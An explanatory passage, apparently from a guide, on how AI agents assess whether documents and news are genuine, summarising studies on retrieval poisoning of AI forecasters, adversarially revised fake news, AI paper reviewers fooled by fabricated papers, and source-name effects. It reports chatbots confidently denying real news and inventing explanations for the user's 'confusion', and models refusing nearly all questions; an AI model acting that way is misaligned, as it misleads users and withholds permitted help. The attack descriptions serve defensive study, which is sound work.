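One kind of method uses the probability that the model assigns to a sentence, on the theory that false sentences get lower probabilities. Another prompts the model for a score, after giving it ten examples and telling it to reason step by step. A third uses the model's internal activations as it processes the claim, instead of its answer.

The team's own method, INTRA, belongs to this last family. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer turns every token into a new list of numbers. For each layer *l*, INTRA takes a weighted average of these lists, *h*(*l*), with learned weights that favour the most informative tokens. A simple classifier turns the average into a probability that the claim is true:

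*p*(*l*) = σ(*W* · *h*(*l*))

Here *W* is another set of learned weights, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. INTRA then combines the layers in the middle third of the model, which had proved more informative than the first and last ones:

score = *b* + sum over the middle layers of β(*l*) × *q*(*p*(*l*))

The function *q* puts the layers' probabilities on a common scale, and training sets *b* and the β values. The results are AUROC scores in percent, so guessing scores 50. These are averages over the nine collections, and except in the last row also over the three small models:

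| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Probability of the sentence | 68.8 |
| Asking the model | 72.0 |
| INTRA | 73.3 |
| Asking the model, with web search results | 77.5 |
| Asking GPT-4.1, without search | 84.0 |

INTRA narrowly beat the other methods that used a small model without search. It needs access to the model's internal numbers, so a developer could build it into a product, but an agent can't apply it to itself while reading. Asking the model worked nearly as well, although the small models refused or failed to answer up to 58% of the time when the claim wasn't in English. GPT-4.1, a much larger OpenAI model, did better from memory than the small models with a search engine, so what a model can check this way depends heavily on how much it has learned.

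The probability of the sentence was also a better guide for well-known people and things than for obscure ones, and it failed on the most obscure. An agent may well know the VAT rate for a given year, but not Harrow's account number.

A false statement isn't necessarily a sign of forgery, either, because it counts against the document only if the supposed author would have known better. If a letter from Harrow gives the wrong year for a famous battle, Harrow's clerk may not know the date. If the letter misspells the street where Harrow has its office, the agent should be much more suspicious.

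### Knowledge or surface pattern

A model that correctly labels a statement false may have recalled the relevant facts, or it may only have detected that the statement sounds like other false ones. It is hard to tell from a test score which it did, and the two methods fail in different situations.

Chen, Huang and Dhingra (2024), in *Real-time Factuality Assessment from Adversarial Feedback*, collected 9,244 items from PolitiFact and 3,212 from Snopes, two American fact-checking websites, and asked models with no search engine how plausible each item was. GPT-4o was nearly perfect on old Snopes items. It did worse on items from around and after the end of its training data, but giving it Google search results largely restored its score. This is what one would expect if the model had been recalling the stories or the published verdicts from its training data.

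On PolitiFact, by contrast, the models did better on recent claims than on old ones, even when the claims were too new to have been in their training data. Chen and colleagues then trained RoBERTa, a much smaller model with far less knowledge of the world, and found the same trend. It persisted when they removed the speaker's name and the date, and when they paraphrased the claims. From reading examples, they concluded that the false claims on the site had become more sensational, so recognising them took less knowledge and more common sense.

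The team then removed the sensational tone. It took 402 real NBC News stories, published too recently to be in the models' training data, and used GPT-4o to add believable errors to each while keeping most of the wording. GPT-4o then revised the errors over several rounds to get past a detector. Without search, GPT-4o's AUROC as a judge fell from 58.5% on the first versions to 48.8% on the last, which is no better than guessing. With Google results, it still scored 86.1% on the last versions. The models are old now, but a newer one would have the same difficulty with the Harrow invoice, in which a fraudster has kept Harrow's wording and changed one number.

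Relying on how a text sounds also leads to false alarms. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (Lai, 2026) asked four models whether articles were real or fake, using 1,421 real articles about celebrities and 379 real hard-news articles about politics, crime and other public affairs, all from one collection. DeepSeek-V3.2 called 17.5% of the entertainment articles and 7.4% of the hard news fake. GPT-5.2's rates were 20.9% and 12.1%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash made few such mistakes and had no comparable gap between the two kinds of news. But a model that called everything real would have made no mistakes in this comparison, so it doesn't show how well Claude and Gemini would catch fake articles.

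Lai's next experiment suggests that the breathless style of celebrity news does not cause the false alarms. When DeepSeek rewrote 50 entertainment articles in the sober style of hard news, its own rate of false alarms on them stayed at 10%, and GPT-5.2's rose from 22% to 32%. Lai then read the reasons that the two models had given for 85 false alarms. In about four in ten, the reasons included that a claim about somebody's private life was impossible to verify, and in about three in ten, that entertainment journalism in general was untrustworthy. Some included both. It is a mistake to count unverifiable claims about private life against an article, because most true statements about people's private lives are impossible for an outsider to verify, and so is most of what businesses write to each other.

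Telling DeepSeek that it was an expert fact-checker of entertainment news corrected 77 of its 155 false alarms, and it still caught about as many fake articles. In a small trial with GPT-5.2, the same instruction corrected only 3 of 33. DeepSeek's verdicts were also unstable. When Lai repeated the original question for 249 articles that DeepSeek had called fake, it called 94 of them real, even at the setting that is supposed to minimise randomness. Asking more than once is therefore a minimum precaution for anyone relying on such a verdict.

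### Improbable events that happened

The system that got the leap year wrong made a more instructive mistake with a video from a building site, where a man had fallen and a steel rod had gone in at his armpit and out at the back of his head. The accident was real, but the copy of GPT-4o that examined the video called it "a highly improbable scenario" and concluded that somebody had probably exaggerated it to attract viewers. The copy with the search engine found no matching news report and also decided that the video was fake. Luo and colleagues point out that the accident may have happened somewhere with little news coverage in English, or that local reporters may have described it in other words.

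Hardly any builder will ever have this accident, but a video of it may still be more likely to be real than a hoax. Suppose that such an accident happens to one builder in a million each year, and that there are 100 million builders. That makes 100 accidents a year. If bystanders post videos of half of them and hoaxers post ten fakes, 50 of the 60 videos are real. The accident's rarity matters only because it limits the number of real accidents, which the agent has to compare with the number of hoaxes. People also post videos because something unusual has happened, so an agent that judges posted videos will see many unusual events.

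The same style of reasoning worked on another video, which announced that an asteroid had hit the Moon. The first copy of GPT-4o called this highly unlikely and noted that no credible report of it existed. It was right because a large impact on the Moon would have been news everywhere. How strongly a lack of reports counts against an event depends on how many people would have reported it, so it is only weak evidence against an event on one building site.

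Such errors were common in FakeTT, one of the study's two video collections. The two copies agreed that 107 of its videos were fake, but 54 of those were real. In the other collection, FakeSV, they agreed that 149 were fake and were wrong about only 10. The copies were the same model with different instructions, so they probably shared many biases about what is likely. The full system did better than either copy because a small network trained on labelled examples weighed their answers and corrected 41 of the 54 FakeTT errors.

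A supplier that has just been bought might change its bank, name and address in the same month, and a payments agent could easily mistake its letter announcing the changes for fraud. The agent should compare how often real firms send such letters with how often fraudsters do.

### Whether a model can recognise its own work

If an agent suspects that a chatbot wrote a document, asking the chatbot doesn't work the way asking a person would. Training sets the numbers that make up a language model, and writing a text doesn't change them. Once the text leaves its context, the model has no memory of it unless other software has saved the text and puts it back in the context. Without that saved text, a model asked "Did you write this?" can only judge whether the document resembles something it might write.

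Image generators have the same limitation. *When AI Tries To Identify AI* (2025), an article by the news agency AFP published by NDTV, describes several cases. A picture shared on social media seemed to show Elizaldy Co, a former Philippine lawmaker caught up in a corruption scandal, in Portugal. People trying to find him asked Google's AI mode whether the picture was real, and it identified it as real. AFP tracked down its creator, a web developer who had made it "for fun" with Google's own image generator. Another fake showed a torchlit march during protests in Pakistan-administered Kashmir. AFP traced it to Google's Gemini, but both Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot identified it as a genuine picture of the protest.

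Chatbots also had trouble with genuine pictures. AFP reports that Columbia University's Tow Center gave seven chatbots ten photographs by photojournalists, and none of the seven correctly identified where the pictures came from.

Gemini found the watermark in the badge photograph from the food delivery hoax, but detecting a watermark doesn't require any memory of making the picture. Ordinary text usually carries no watermark. A model could still measure how predictable each word is to it, since its own writing tends to score as predictable. But a standard contract clause will also score as predictable, because the model was trained on thousands like it. Even correctly identifying text as AI-written would do little to show whether a document is genuine, since a chatbot can draft a genuine invoice.

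The question is more serious when the agent is the supposed author. Some agents keep notes in files so they can continue a task another day. Suppose the furniture maker's agent opens such a file and reads "Phoned Harrow on Tuesday, new bank account confirmed." The agent can't remember making the call or writing the note. The note may sound like the agent's own writing, but anyone who can use the same model and save a file to the agent's notes folder could have produced it.

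## Reports of events after the model's training

A model's training data don't cover events after its training cutoff, even front-page news. Suppose Harrow's letter says it has a new account because its old bank collapsed in June, and the agent has no information about the collapse. That counts against the letter only if the model's training data extend past June.

Suppose the model can recall 95% of the bank collapses before its cutoff (another invented figure). If June was before the cutoff, the model would fail to recall 5% of real collapses and all invented ones. Failing to recall a collapse therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.05 ÷ 1, which cuts the odds that it is real by a factor of 20. If June was after the cutoff, the model would fail to recall every collapse, real or invented, so the ratio is 1 ÷ 1 and the failure is not evidence either way.

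This rule would be easy to apply if models could identify where their knowledge ends. *LLMLagBench* (2025), a benchmark that tests models on dated events, found that one model can have several partial cutoffs because it picks up knowledge in different phases of training. The cutoffs that developers announce and those that models report could be wrong by months or even years.

A genuine document from long after the model's training cutoff will contradict some of what the model remembers, because ministers resign and companies change their names. Checking a document against known facts can therefore favor a forgery. If a forger writes a letter using a model with equally old knowledge, the letter may agree with the agent's memory better than a real one would.

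### True news that chatbots denied

On 3 January 2026, the United States attacked Caracas and captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. A little before 9 a.m. Eastern time that day, Wired asked the free versions of several chatbots why this had happened, according to Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*. ChatGPT answered, "That didn't happen." It blamed the user's confusion on things like "sensational headlines" and "social media misinformation", according to Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*. The AI search service Perplexity also denied the capture, while Claude and Google's chatbot got the news right.

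Wired called the wrong answers "expected behavior" because the training data of that version of ChatGPT ended in September 2024. *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (CJR, 2026), by Columbia University's Tow Center, instead attributes the errors to inconsistent decisions about when to search. When the Tow Center asked the same question two days later, ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly, and OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in that time.

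The training cutoff and the lack of a search explain why ChatGPT had no information about the raid, but not why it denied the raid. It could have answered that it had no record of such an event, but that one might have happened since September 2024. Instead, it treated the missing information as proof that the raid hadn't happened, then made up an explanation for the user's supposed mistake.

ChatGPT had only a question to go on, but Google's Gemini 3 rejected actual news reports. In November 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried to convince it, with web search switched off, that the year was 2025. He showed it news articles and images, which it dismissed as fabricated, according to The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion* (2025). *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* (2025) reports another case, in which its author asked the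 model to edit a nonfiction newsletter about AI. In its reasoning, Gemini called the newsletter "a purely fictional scenario". The instructions at the start of its context gave the correct date, 18 November 2025, but Gemini took this for part of the fiction.

Web search doesn't always solve the problem, because a model can doubt the search results too. The forum post *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* (2026) quotes Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning that 2026 news pages mentioning a second Trump term suggested "alternate reality or satire". Gemini still nearly always reached a reasonable answer, but only after a lot of work on what it treated as a hypothetical.

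This disbelief seems to be largely a habit learned in training, not an unavoidable result of the cutoff. In *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, a Google DeepMind interpretability team gave Gemini 800 prompts asking it to summarise documents dated 2026, and counted how often it doubted that the year was 2026. The team started with a version of Gemini 3 Flash that had not yet learned from example answers, and trained several copies on the same 10,000 prompts with answers written by different models. The copy trained on another Gemini model's answers doubted the date, but the doubt largely disappeared in copies trained on answers from other companies' models. All the copies started with the same gap in their knowledge, so the gap alone can't have caused the difference.

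Deleting the 734 of the 10,000 examples that mentioned a date had almost no effect on the habit. It went away only when the team kept the prompts from those examples and replaced Gemini's answers with answers by other models.

### Measuring the disbelief

In an older test, *RealFactBench*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to label claims from fact-checking sites and other sources as true, false or unknown. GPT-4o scored 70.07% on claims from before 2024 and 48.74% on claims from 2025, which it was too old to know about. These scores average the F1 scores for true and false claims, and F1 balances missed cases against false alarms. The correlation between GPT-4o's verdicts and the truth fell from 0.405 to −0.022, where 0 is no better than guessing. It answered "unknown" for 29% of the 2025 claims, up from 7.5% of the earlier ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's F1 score fell less, from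 72.9% to 64.4%.

A lower score could mean that GPT-4o rejected true claims, accepted false ones, or both. The experiment also doesn't show exactly how much a search engine helps. GPT-4o's overall score rose from 64.5% to 83.8% with search, but to save money Yang and colleagues retested only the claims it had got wrong. The higher score therefore leaves out any errors that search might have introduced on the other claims.

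*HALLMARK* (2026) counts false alarms separately, and its task, deciding whether a reference in a bibliography is real or made up, is closer to judging a document. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 has a later cutoff than its GPT-5.1. On real references from 2024 and earlier, which were too recent for GPT-5.1 but not for GPT-5.4, the newer model's false alarm rate was 28 percentage points lower. It didn't achieve this by answering "uncertain" more often.

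That looks like an effect of the cutoff, but the rate fell further, by 42 points, on references from 2025, most of which came after both models' cutoffs. *HALLMARK* suggests that these references were still less unfamiliar to GPT-5.4, because its cutoff was closer to 2025. GPT-5.4 may also be less likely than GPT-5.1 to judge a reference fake, whatever its date. Because the two models were trained differently, comparing them can't separate these explanations.

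People make the same kind of mistake. *Fact-check?* (2026) cites a review of 67 experimental articles that found people are worse at recognising true news than false news. It also reports that only 11% of PolitiFact's verdicts are "true" or "mostly true". Training on such sites exposes a model to many more debunkings than confirmations, which might make it too ready to reject a claim, though this is only a guess about the cause.

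### One invented article among real ones

Models sometimes accept reports they can't confirm. Many of the best AI forecasting systems search the news before making a prediction. *One Fabrication Is Enough* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) tested what happens when someone who knows only the question publishes a false news story for such a system to find. The models almost always accepted the story.

Zhang and Stadie used 183 questions about share prices and 308 questions from prediction markets about sports, politics and economic figures. For each question, a model that wasn't part of the test wrote a news report about an invented event that favoured one answer. The report contained no instructions to the forecaster. Zhang and Stadie placed it above four genuine retrieved passages and compared the resulting forecast with the one the same system made from genuine news alone. To check what the models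 already knew, they also asked them about some 20 events from 2026 without giving them access to the news, and every model answered "unknown" each time.

If the original forecast opposed the invented article, the new one usually switched to the article's side:

| | Share-price questions | Prediction-market questions |
|---|---|---|
| Opposing forecasts reversed after reading the invented article | 82% | 74% |
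| Opposing forecasts reversed without reading it | 17% | 5% |
| Decisions changed by the invented article | 64% | 52% |
| Decisions changed by a genuine article in the same position | 22% | 17% |

The second row shows how much forecasts change by chance. Share price forecasts change more by chance because many of them were close to zero. The reversal rate on share prices ranged from 75% for Claude Sonnet 5 and GLM-5.3 Flash to 97% for Grok 4.20. Sports forecasts were reversed less often (51%) than political ones (88%).

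In one example, a system forecast that Disney's shares would rise by 1.4% over five days. Its search then returned an invented report of a $2.5 billion fine, and the system forecast a fall of 2.4%.

A genuine article in the same position had about a third of the effect. Zhang and Stadie rightly conclude that the effect comes from the invented claim and not from the presence of a new document. But this doesn't mean that being invented made the claim persuasive. The genuine articles were other news from the same weeks, while the invented ones were written to bear on the question. For share prices, the team also kept only the invented articles that had moved another model's forecast in the intended direction. A genuine report of a $2.5 billion fine would presumably have moved the Disney forecast about as much, and it should have, because forecasts should take surprising news into account.

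The reversals therefore show that models gave an unconfirmed report roughly the weight that a confirmed one deserves. Whether this is a mistake depends on how many such reports are genuine. If 99 in 100 are, a forecaster loses little accuracy by believing them all. But the share could be much lower among recent, dramatic reports with only one source if people can make money by moving the forecast.

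### Doubts that changed nothing

Zhang and Stadie also had a model label the reasons the forecasters gave, and checked a sample of the labels. In 95% of the forecasts based on a single search, the forecaster cited the invented event as a reason. The forecaster questioned whether the event had happened in only 6%. Every forecaster had been warned in its instructions that evidence "may be incomplete or unreliable" and told to weigh it critically, so a general warning isn't enough.

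More elaborate systems search more widely, which helps forecasting but also led them to find the forged article more often. The team rebuilt two leading systems from their published descriptions: the AIA Forecaster, in which ten agents search separately and a supervisor reviews their forecasts, and a system by the AI company xAI that averages eight runs of Grok. On share-price questions, the AIA Forecaster's own searches found the article in 88% of runs and the Grok system's in 90%, compared with 17% for a system that searched once.

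Reading more diluted the article to one passage in about 22. When the team made sure that every system saw the article, the AIA Forecaster reversed 54% of the share-price forecasts that opposed it, compared with 80% for single-search systems using the same models. But with Grok 4.20 as its model, the AIA Forecaster reversed 96%.

The AIA supervisor was the only component that looked at sourcing. In 29% of its runs, it noted that the event rested on a single wire report or was missing from other coverage. It was right to note this, but it may replace the agents' average only when it is highly confident in its own forecast, which happened in 10 of 300 runs. When the system searched for itself, the supervisor replaced the average in 15 of 180 runs. In 11 of those, the change moved the forecast towards the invented article, which the supervisor's own searches had also found. A supervisor that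 isn't sure whether an event happened will rarely be highly confident about its consequences, so the rule tends to discard its forecast when its doubts matter.

Contradictory evidence didn't make the models cautious either. For 41 share-price questions, the team added a second invented article that argued for the opposite direction. The models mentioned the conflict in their written reasons in 83% of cases, but didn't hedge on the direction in any of the 614. The share of forecasts too small to act on fell from 68% with genuine news alone to 31% with the two invented articles. Reversing the order of the articles changed the forecast for the chip maker Texas Instruments from a 4.0% rise to a 6.5% fall.

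A company that tracks only its forecaster's overall accuracy might never notice the effect of invented articles. For share prices, the forecaster got the direction right 48% of the time without the articles and 52% with them, a difference within the range of chance. But accuracy fell from 50% to 15% when the article pointed the wrong way, and rose from 46% to 86% when it happened to point the right way.

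### When nearly half of the real news looks false

The forecasting models had only been asked to make predictions, so they might have spotted the invented articles if asked to look for them. To test this, Zhang and Stadie took 195 of the five-passage sets and showed four models one passage at a time. They gave the models the current date, said the passage came from a news archive, and asked whether it was fabricated.

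The models flagged 97.9% of the fabrications, which sounds excellent, but they also flagged 45.7% of the genuine passages. As with Schnell's detector of AI-written essays, what a flag is worth depends on the base rate. If 1% of passages are fabricated, then among 10,000 passages the models flag 98 fabrications and 4,524 genuine ones, so a flagged passage has only a 2% chance of being fabricated. If 20% are fabricated, as in this experiment, the chance is 35%. The models differed a good deal:

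| Model | Fabrications flagged | Genuine passages flagged | Chance that a flagged passage is fabricated, if 1% are | The same, if 20% are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 91.8% | 19.9% | 4.5% | 54% |
| GPT-5.6 | 100% | 41.7% | 2.4% | 37% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 100% | 53.3% | 1.9% | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 68.1% | 1.5% | 27% |
| All four | 97.9% | 45.7% | 2.1% | 35% |

GLM-5.3 Flash missed the most fabrications, but its flags were the most reliable. Three models caught every fabrication, partly because they flagged so many reports.

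The models' judgments are more informative when they don't flag a passage. They let through 54.3% of the genuine passages and only 2.1% of the fabrications, a likelihood ratio of 26 in favour of genuineness. If 20% of passages are fabricated, one that the models let through has only about a 1% chance of being a fabrication. This holds only for fabrications like the ones in the test, not for ones that a forger has revised until the same model lets them through.

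Zhang and Stadie conclude that the model cannot verify the article, and that genuine and invented news look alike to it. The first claim is true if verifying means checking beyond the text and the model's memory, since the models had no search tool. The second goes too far. When Zhang and Stadie told the models that exactly one of the five passages was fabricated, the models picked the right one in 94% of sets, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. If the models had known nothing beyond their yes-or-no verdicts and had chosen at random among the passages they had flagged (nearly three of the five on average), they would have been right only about 40% of the time.

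So the models can rank passages by how suspicious they look, but they lack a usable threshold for calling one fabricated. A model that has been told exactly one passage is fabricated can pick the most suspicious one without a threshold. The four genuine passages may also have helped by showing the model what that month's news looked like.

One explanation is that all reports of events after the cutoff look somewhat suspicious to a model, and invented ones look slightly more so. A threshold that works for familiar news would then also flag much of the genuine new material. In a related test, three of the models flagged 34% of the genuine passages the system had retrieved, but 47% of the genuine articles the team had added as fresh news. Lai found a bias against entertainment news, however, so unfamiliarity can't be the only reason for false alarms.

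The question may have made matters worse, because it allowed only "true" or "false" and gave no base rate. A developer could ask for a score instead, run the model on a few hundred recent articles known to be genuine, and set the threshold so that it flags, say, 5% of them. The experiment didn't test this, so it doesn't show how many fabrications such a threshold would still catch. An agent with a single document and no recent genuine ones to compare it with can't set a threshold this way.

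### The price of filtering the news

Zhang and Stadie tried two defences. The first puts the same question to the model about each retrieved passage and removes the passages it calls fabricated. The second splits the archive into eight parts, makes a separate forecast from each, and reports the median, so that a single false article can affect only one of the eight forecasts. Against one invented article, the filter cut the share of reversed forecasts from 74% to 23%, and splitting the archive cut it from 82% to 14%.

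With both defences on and no false articles in the archive, the filter discarded 39% of the genuine passages it read. If one passage in 1,000 is fabricated, a filter with this error rate discards about 390 genuine passages to catch it. The defences changed 29% of the system's decisions, but rerunning the undefended system changed 9%, so the defences account for about 20 of the 29 points. The share of forecasts too small to act on rose from 62% to 76%, and each forecast took 48 model calls instead of one.

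The team detected no loss of accuracy on days without an attack, but forecasts of share prices over a few days are too noisy to show a small loss. An attacker who knows about either defence can adapt to it with little effort, and one who puts in more effort can weaken even the combination. A system that searches the open web can use only the filter, because it can't split the web into parts.

### Briefing a model on the tactics of misinformation

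A model that has no facts about an event could still judge how a report of it tries to persuade. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*. They used GPT-4o to identify the persuasion tactics in 214,646 claims that fact-checkers had examined, in 51 languages, and sorted the tactics into 13 groups, such as appeals to authority, appeals to fear and conspiracy theories. From this they wrote a briefing on how common each tactic is and which ones tend to occur together. The full version ended with a reminder that a persuasive tactic doesn't by itself make a claim false.

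The judge was GPT-4o-mini, a small, old model whose training data end in October 2023. Playing the part of various American adults, it rated how believable claims about later events were, on a scale from 1 to 7. Forty claims were true and came from news outlets and official sources. GPT-4o had written the other 240, which were false. These are the average differences between the ratings of true and false claims:

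| Briefing | True claims rated higher by |
|---|---|
| None | 0.77 |
| A prompt to think about accuracy | 0.77 |
| The reminder alone | 1.00 |
| The tactics alone | 1.61 |
| The tactics and the reminder | 2.06 |

The full briefing raised the average rating of true claims from 4.03 to 4.69 and lowered that of false ones from 3.25 to 2.63, so it didn't just make the model more suspicious of every claim. It helped most with the claims the model knew least about. For false claims on which GPT-4o-mini reported having no factual basis, the difference was 0.28 without a briefing and 1.66 with the full one.

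The model's AUROC, which depends only on how it ranks the claims, rose from about 68% with no briefing to about 82% with the tactics alone. Adding the reminder spread the ratings further apart but didn't improve their order, so the AUROC rose no further.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash got better at separating true claims from false ones only when it was also given the reminder. Given the tactics alone, it lowered its average rating of true claims from 5.26 to 4.82 but didn't lower its rating of false ones. On claims it had no facts about, the difference between its ratings of true and false claims shrank from 0.88 to 0.44 with the tactics alone, but grew to 1.96 with the reminder added. A developer who only teaches a model what misinformation looks like may therefore get a model that disbelieves more true news.

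People gained much less. Among 749 American adults, the full briefing increased the difference by 0.23 points, which wasn't statistically significant. The gain was 0.42 points on claims about topics the participants found unfamiliar. Their belief in true claims stayed the same.

A weakness of the study is that every false claim came from GPT-4o while the true ones came from people and institutions, so the judges may partly have learned to notice how GPT-4o writes when it invents a claim. Guo and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion to AI-generated misinformation. The briefing also helps a reader little when a text isn't written to provoke strong feelings. The invented articles in Zhang and Stadie's experiments read like ordinary wire reports, and a forged letter from Harrow could mention its bank's collapse in one dull sentence above the new account number.

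## Documents that look official

People trust a hospital's discharge note more than a stranger's advice on a forum, usually without having checked either. Normally a clinician who examined the patient wrote the note and has to answer for any mistakes. Reviewers normally read a journal article before it is published, and an editor normally reads a news agency's report. These processes remove some errors and leave marks on the text, such as standard headings, abbreviations, reference lists and datelines. Readers who see these marks infer that the process took place.

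An agent that has only the text depends heavily on this inference, because it can see the marks but has to guess at the process behind them. A forger can copy the marks without following the process, and the food delivery hoax showed that language models have made this easy.

### False advice in hospital notes

Mahmud Omar and colleagues measured how often language models accept false medical advice in different formats, in a study that *The Lancet Digital Health* published in February 2026. They gave 20 models more than 3.4 million prompts, according to Dennstädt's *Medical False Statements*. Two physicians inserted one false recommendation into each of a set of real discharge notes, according to *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*. The false recommendation in one note was that patients bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus should drink cold milk. The team also used 140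 health rumours from social media and, according to Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, 300 short cases written by physicians.

The models accepted the false advice in 46.1% of the discharge notes and 8.9% of the Reddit posts, even though they had been told to look for it. Science-Based Medicine quotes a typical prompt, which asked the model to review a recommendation and indicate whether it contained anything medically incorrect. GPT-4o did best, accepting 10.6% of the false claims overall, while some small models accepted more than 60%.

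The formats differed in their claims as well as their style, so the results don't show that clinical style makes a false claim believable. The social media set consisted of widely circulated rumours, including one about rectal garlic, and the models' training data may well have included debunkings of them. The physicians made up the advice in the notes, and some of it was quite mild, such as avoiding citrus before a laboratory test. The models also rarely accepted the false claims in the simulated cases, although physicians had written those too.

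A better test of authority keeps the claim the same and changes only who supports it. Adding to the prompt that a senior clinician endorsed the advice raised acceptance from 32% to 35%, while adding that many people supported it lowered acceptance to about one in eight. The models may have learned that claims of popular support tend to accompany bad advice.

Every text in the study contained something false, according to a summary that the University of Nebraska Medical Center republished in *Large language models and misinformation*. The study therefore can't show how often the models would have rejected sound advice. One medical model, MediPhi, accepted no false claims, because it refused to answer almost every question.

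### When it is reasonable to rely on form

It can be reasonable for an agent to trust the same advice more in a discharge note than on a forum. Suppose that 99% of the recommendations in discharge notes are sound, but only half of those on forums are (both figures are invented). An agent reads the advice about cold milk and, from its medical knowledge, judges it ten times as likely to appear among bad recommendations as among sound ones. In a note, the odds that the advice is sound fall from 99 to 1 to about 10 to 1, so the agent should still think it is probably sound. On a forum, the same judgment lowers the odds from even to 1 to 10, so the agent should think the advice is probably bad.

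However, the 99% figure applies to notes that came from a hospital, and the agent knows only that its text looks like one. If people have put bad advice in one in five such texts, the chance that the cold milk advice is sound drops from 91% to 28%, even if the text the agent reads is exactly the same.

The agent needs to consider who could have supplied the text and what they would gain by doing so. It can largely trust an official-looking discharge note from a record system that only hospital staff can write to. The same note in a stranger's email is weak evidence, because anyone who knows what a discharge note looks like could have written it. An invoice in Harrow's usual layout that asks for payment to Harrow's usual account is also fairly safe to accept, because an outside fraudster would make no money from it.

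### What an institution's name is worth

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, kept the claims the same and changed only the stated source. They tested 13 open-weight models, meaning models that anyone can download. Each model saw two tables about a fictional person, building or event that disagreed on one detail, such as a woman's nationality, and had to choose between the two versions. The team measured how much naming the sources changed the answer:

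preference = probability of an answer with sources − its probability without sources

If a model gives an answer a 50% probability without sources, and 65% when a government registry supports it and a social media user supports the alternative, the model's preference for the registry is 15 percentage points. The tables appeared in both orders because models also tend to favour items in a certain position.

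Overall, the models ranked governments first, newspapers second, and private individuals and social media users last. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. But all the sources were invented, so the models had no track records to judge them by. They were responding to the kind of name, such as "Civil Registry", which a forger could also put on a document.

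When the table from a social media user appeared twice under the same username, the models' preference moved towards it by 30 points on average, and every model now favoured it over the government's table. Two copies under different usernames moved the preference by 34 points, but a single table naming both users moved it by only 6, and the models still favoured the government's. A second copy from the same user therefore had about five times the effect of a second name, even though the copy adds no evidence and a second user might be another witness. Copied reports of a real event can sway a model in the same way.

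Telling the models to weigh credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. It worked better to train a copy of Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, to answer as the original did when nothing was repeated. Combined with a prompt about credibility, this training cut the effect of repetition by 79.2% in one comparison and kept 72.5% of the original preference for the government. In all these tests, the models saw bare tables and answered immediately, without written reasoning, so the effects might be smaller in a model that reasons before it answers.

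Preferring a government registry to a stranger is sensible on average. Telling reliable news sites from unreliable ones is harder, and models do it badly. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, such as what percentage of Americans viewed God as a judge in 1973. They then told the model what figure a real news site gave, and asked again. In nearly 670,000 trials, how far the models changed their answers was almost unrelated to the site's reliability. The site's popularity mattered about twice as much, though that effect was small too. Newer and larger models were no better, but simple instructions, such as to rate the source's reliability first, helped.

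A forger can also exploit someone else's reputation by imitating their name. In *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026) showed twelve models pairs of news stories with the same content under different outlets' names. The larger models in particular strongly preferred some outlets, and telling models to disregard the source made little difference. Many treated an outlet's web address or social media handle much like its name if the spelling was similar. GPT-4.1-Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time under its full name, but 53% under the handle @apfactcheck. If models rely on resemblance, a lookalike address might work almost as well as a real one, and Khan and colleagues warn of such impersonation.

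AI models can find a speaker more credible when the speaker's vocabulary fits their role. Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, had six models rate meaningless statements that came from either a scientist or a spiritual leader. When the statements were in New Age language, the models mostly found the spiritual leader more credible, while people in an earlier study had favoured the scientist. With equally meaningless statements in the language of physics, the spiritual leader's ratings fell in every test, and most of the models favoured the scientist. This finding is tentative because there were only two statements in each style. But a forger can easily match vocabulary to role, for example by making a letter about bank details sound as if a bookkeeper wrote it.

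### Fabricated papers and AI reviewers

In *BadScientist* (2025), Jiang, Feng and colleagues tested whether AI reviewers look past a scientific paper's form, as reviewers are supposed to. They had GPT-5 write papers about experiments nobody had run, with invented data and charts, using five tactics to make the papers persuasive. Three other OpenAI models, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, then scored each paper.

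The team set the pass mark at 7 so that the panel would accept about the same share of real submissions as ICLR 2025, a leading machine learning conference, which accepted 32%. The team also tried a lower pass mark of 6.67, at which a real paper had at least a 50% chance of acceptance by human reviewers.

| Tactic | Accepted at 7 | Accepted at 6.67 | Papers where any reviewer questioned integrity |
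|---|---|---|---|
| Extraordinary improvements | 67.0% | 82.0% | 39.5% |
| Favourable choice of comparisons | 32.0% | 49.0% | 35.2% |
| Elaborate statistics | 53.5% | 69.7% | 31.8% |
| Polished presentation | 44.0% | 59.0% | 30.6% |
| A proof with a hidden gap | 35.4% | 53.5% | 34.1% |
| All five | 52.0% | 69.0% | 51.7% |

With every tactic, the fabricated papers did at least as well as real submissions at the stricter threshold. The most successful tactic was to claim enormous improvements, which should have made the reviewers more careful.

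The reviewers noticed problems but often passed the papers anyway. Depending on the tactic, o3 gave a passing score to between 26% and 52% of the papers whose integrity it had questioned. The rates for o4-mini were higher, but they are based on too few questioned papers to mean much. Zhang and Stadie's forecasting systems had the same weakness, as doubts in their written reasoning barely affected the results.

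Jiang and colleagues then mixed 50 fabricated papers with 50 real ones and told the reviewers to look for fabrication while reviewing. The share of papers with at least one warning rose from 57% to 86%, but the share accepted at the stricter threshold also rose, from 28% to 44%. Since half the papers were real, some of the extra acceptances may have been deserved.

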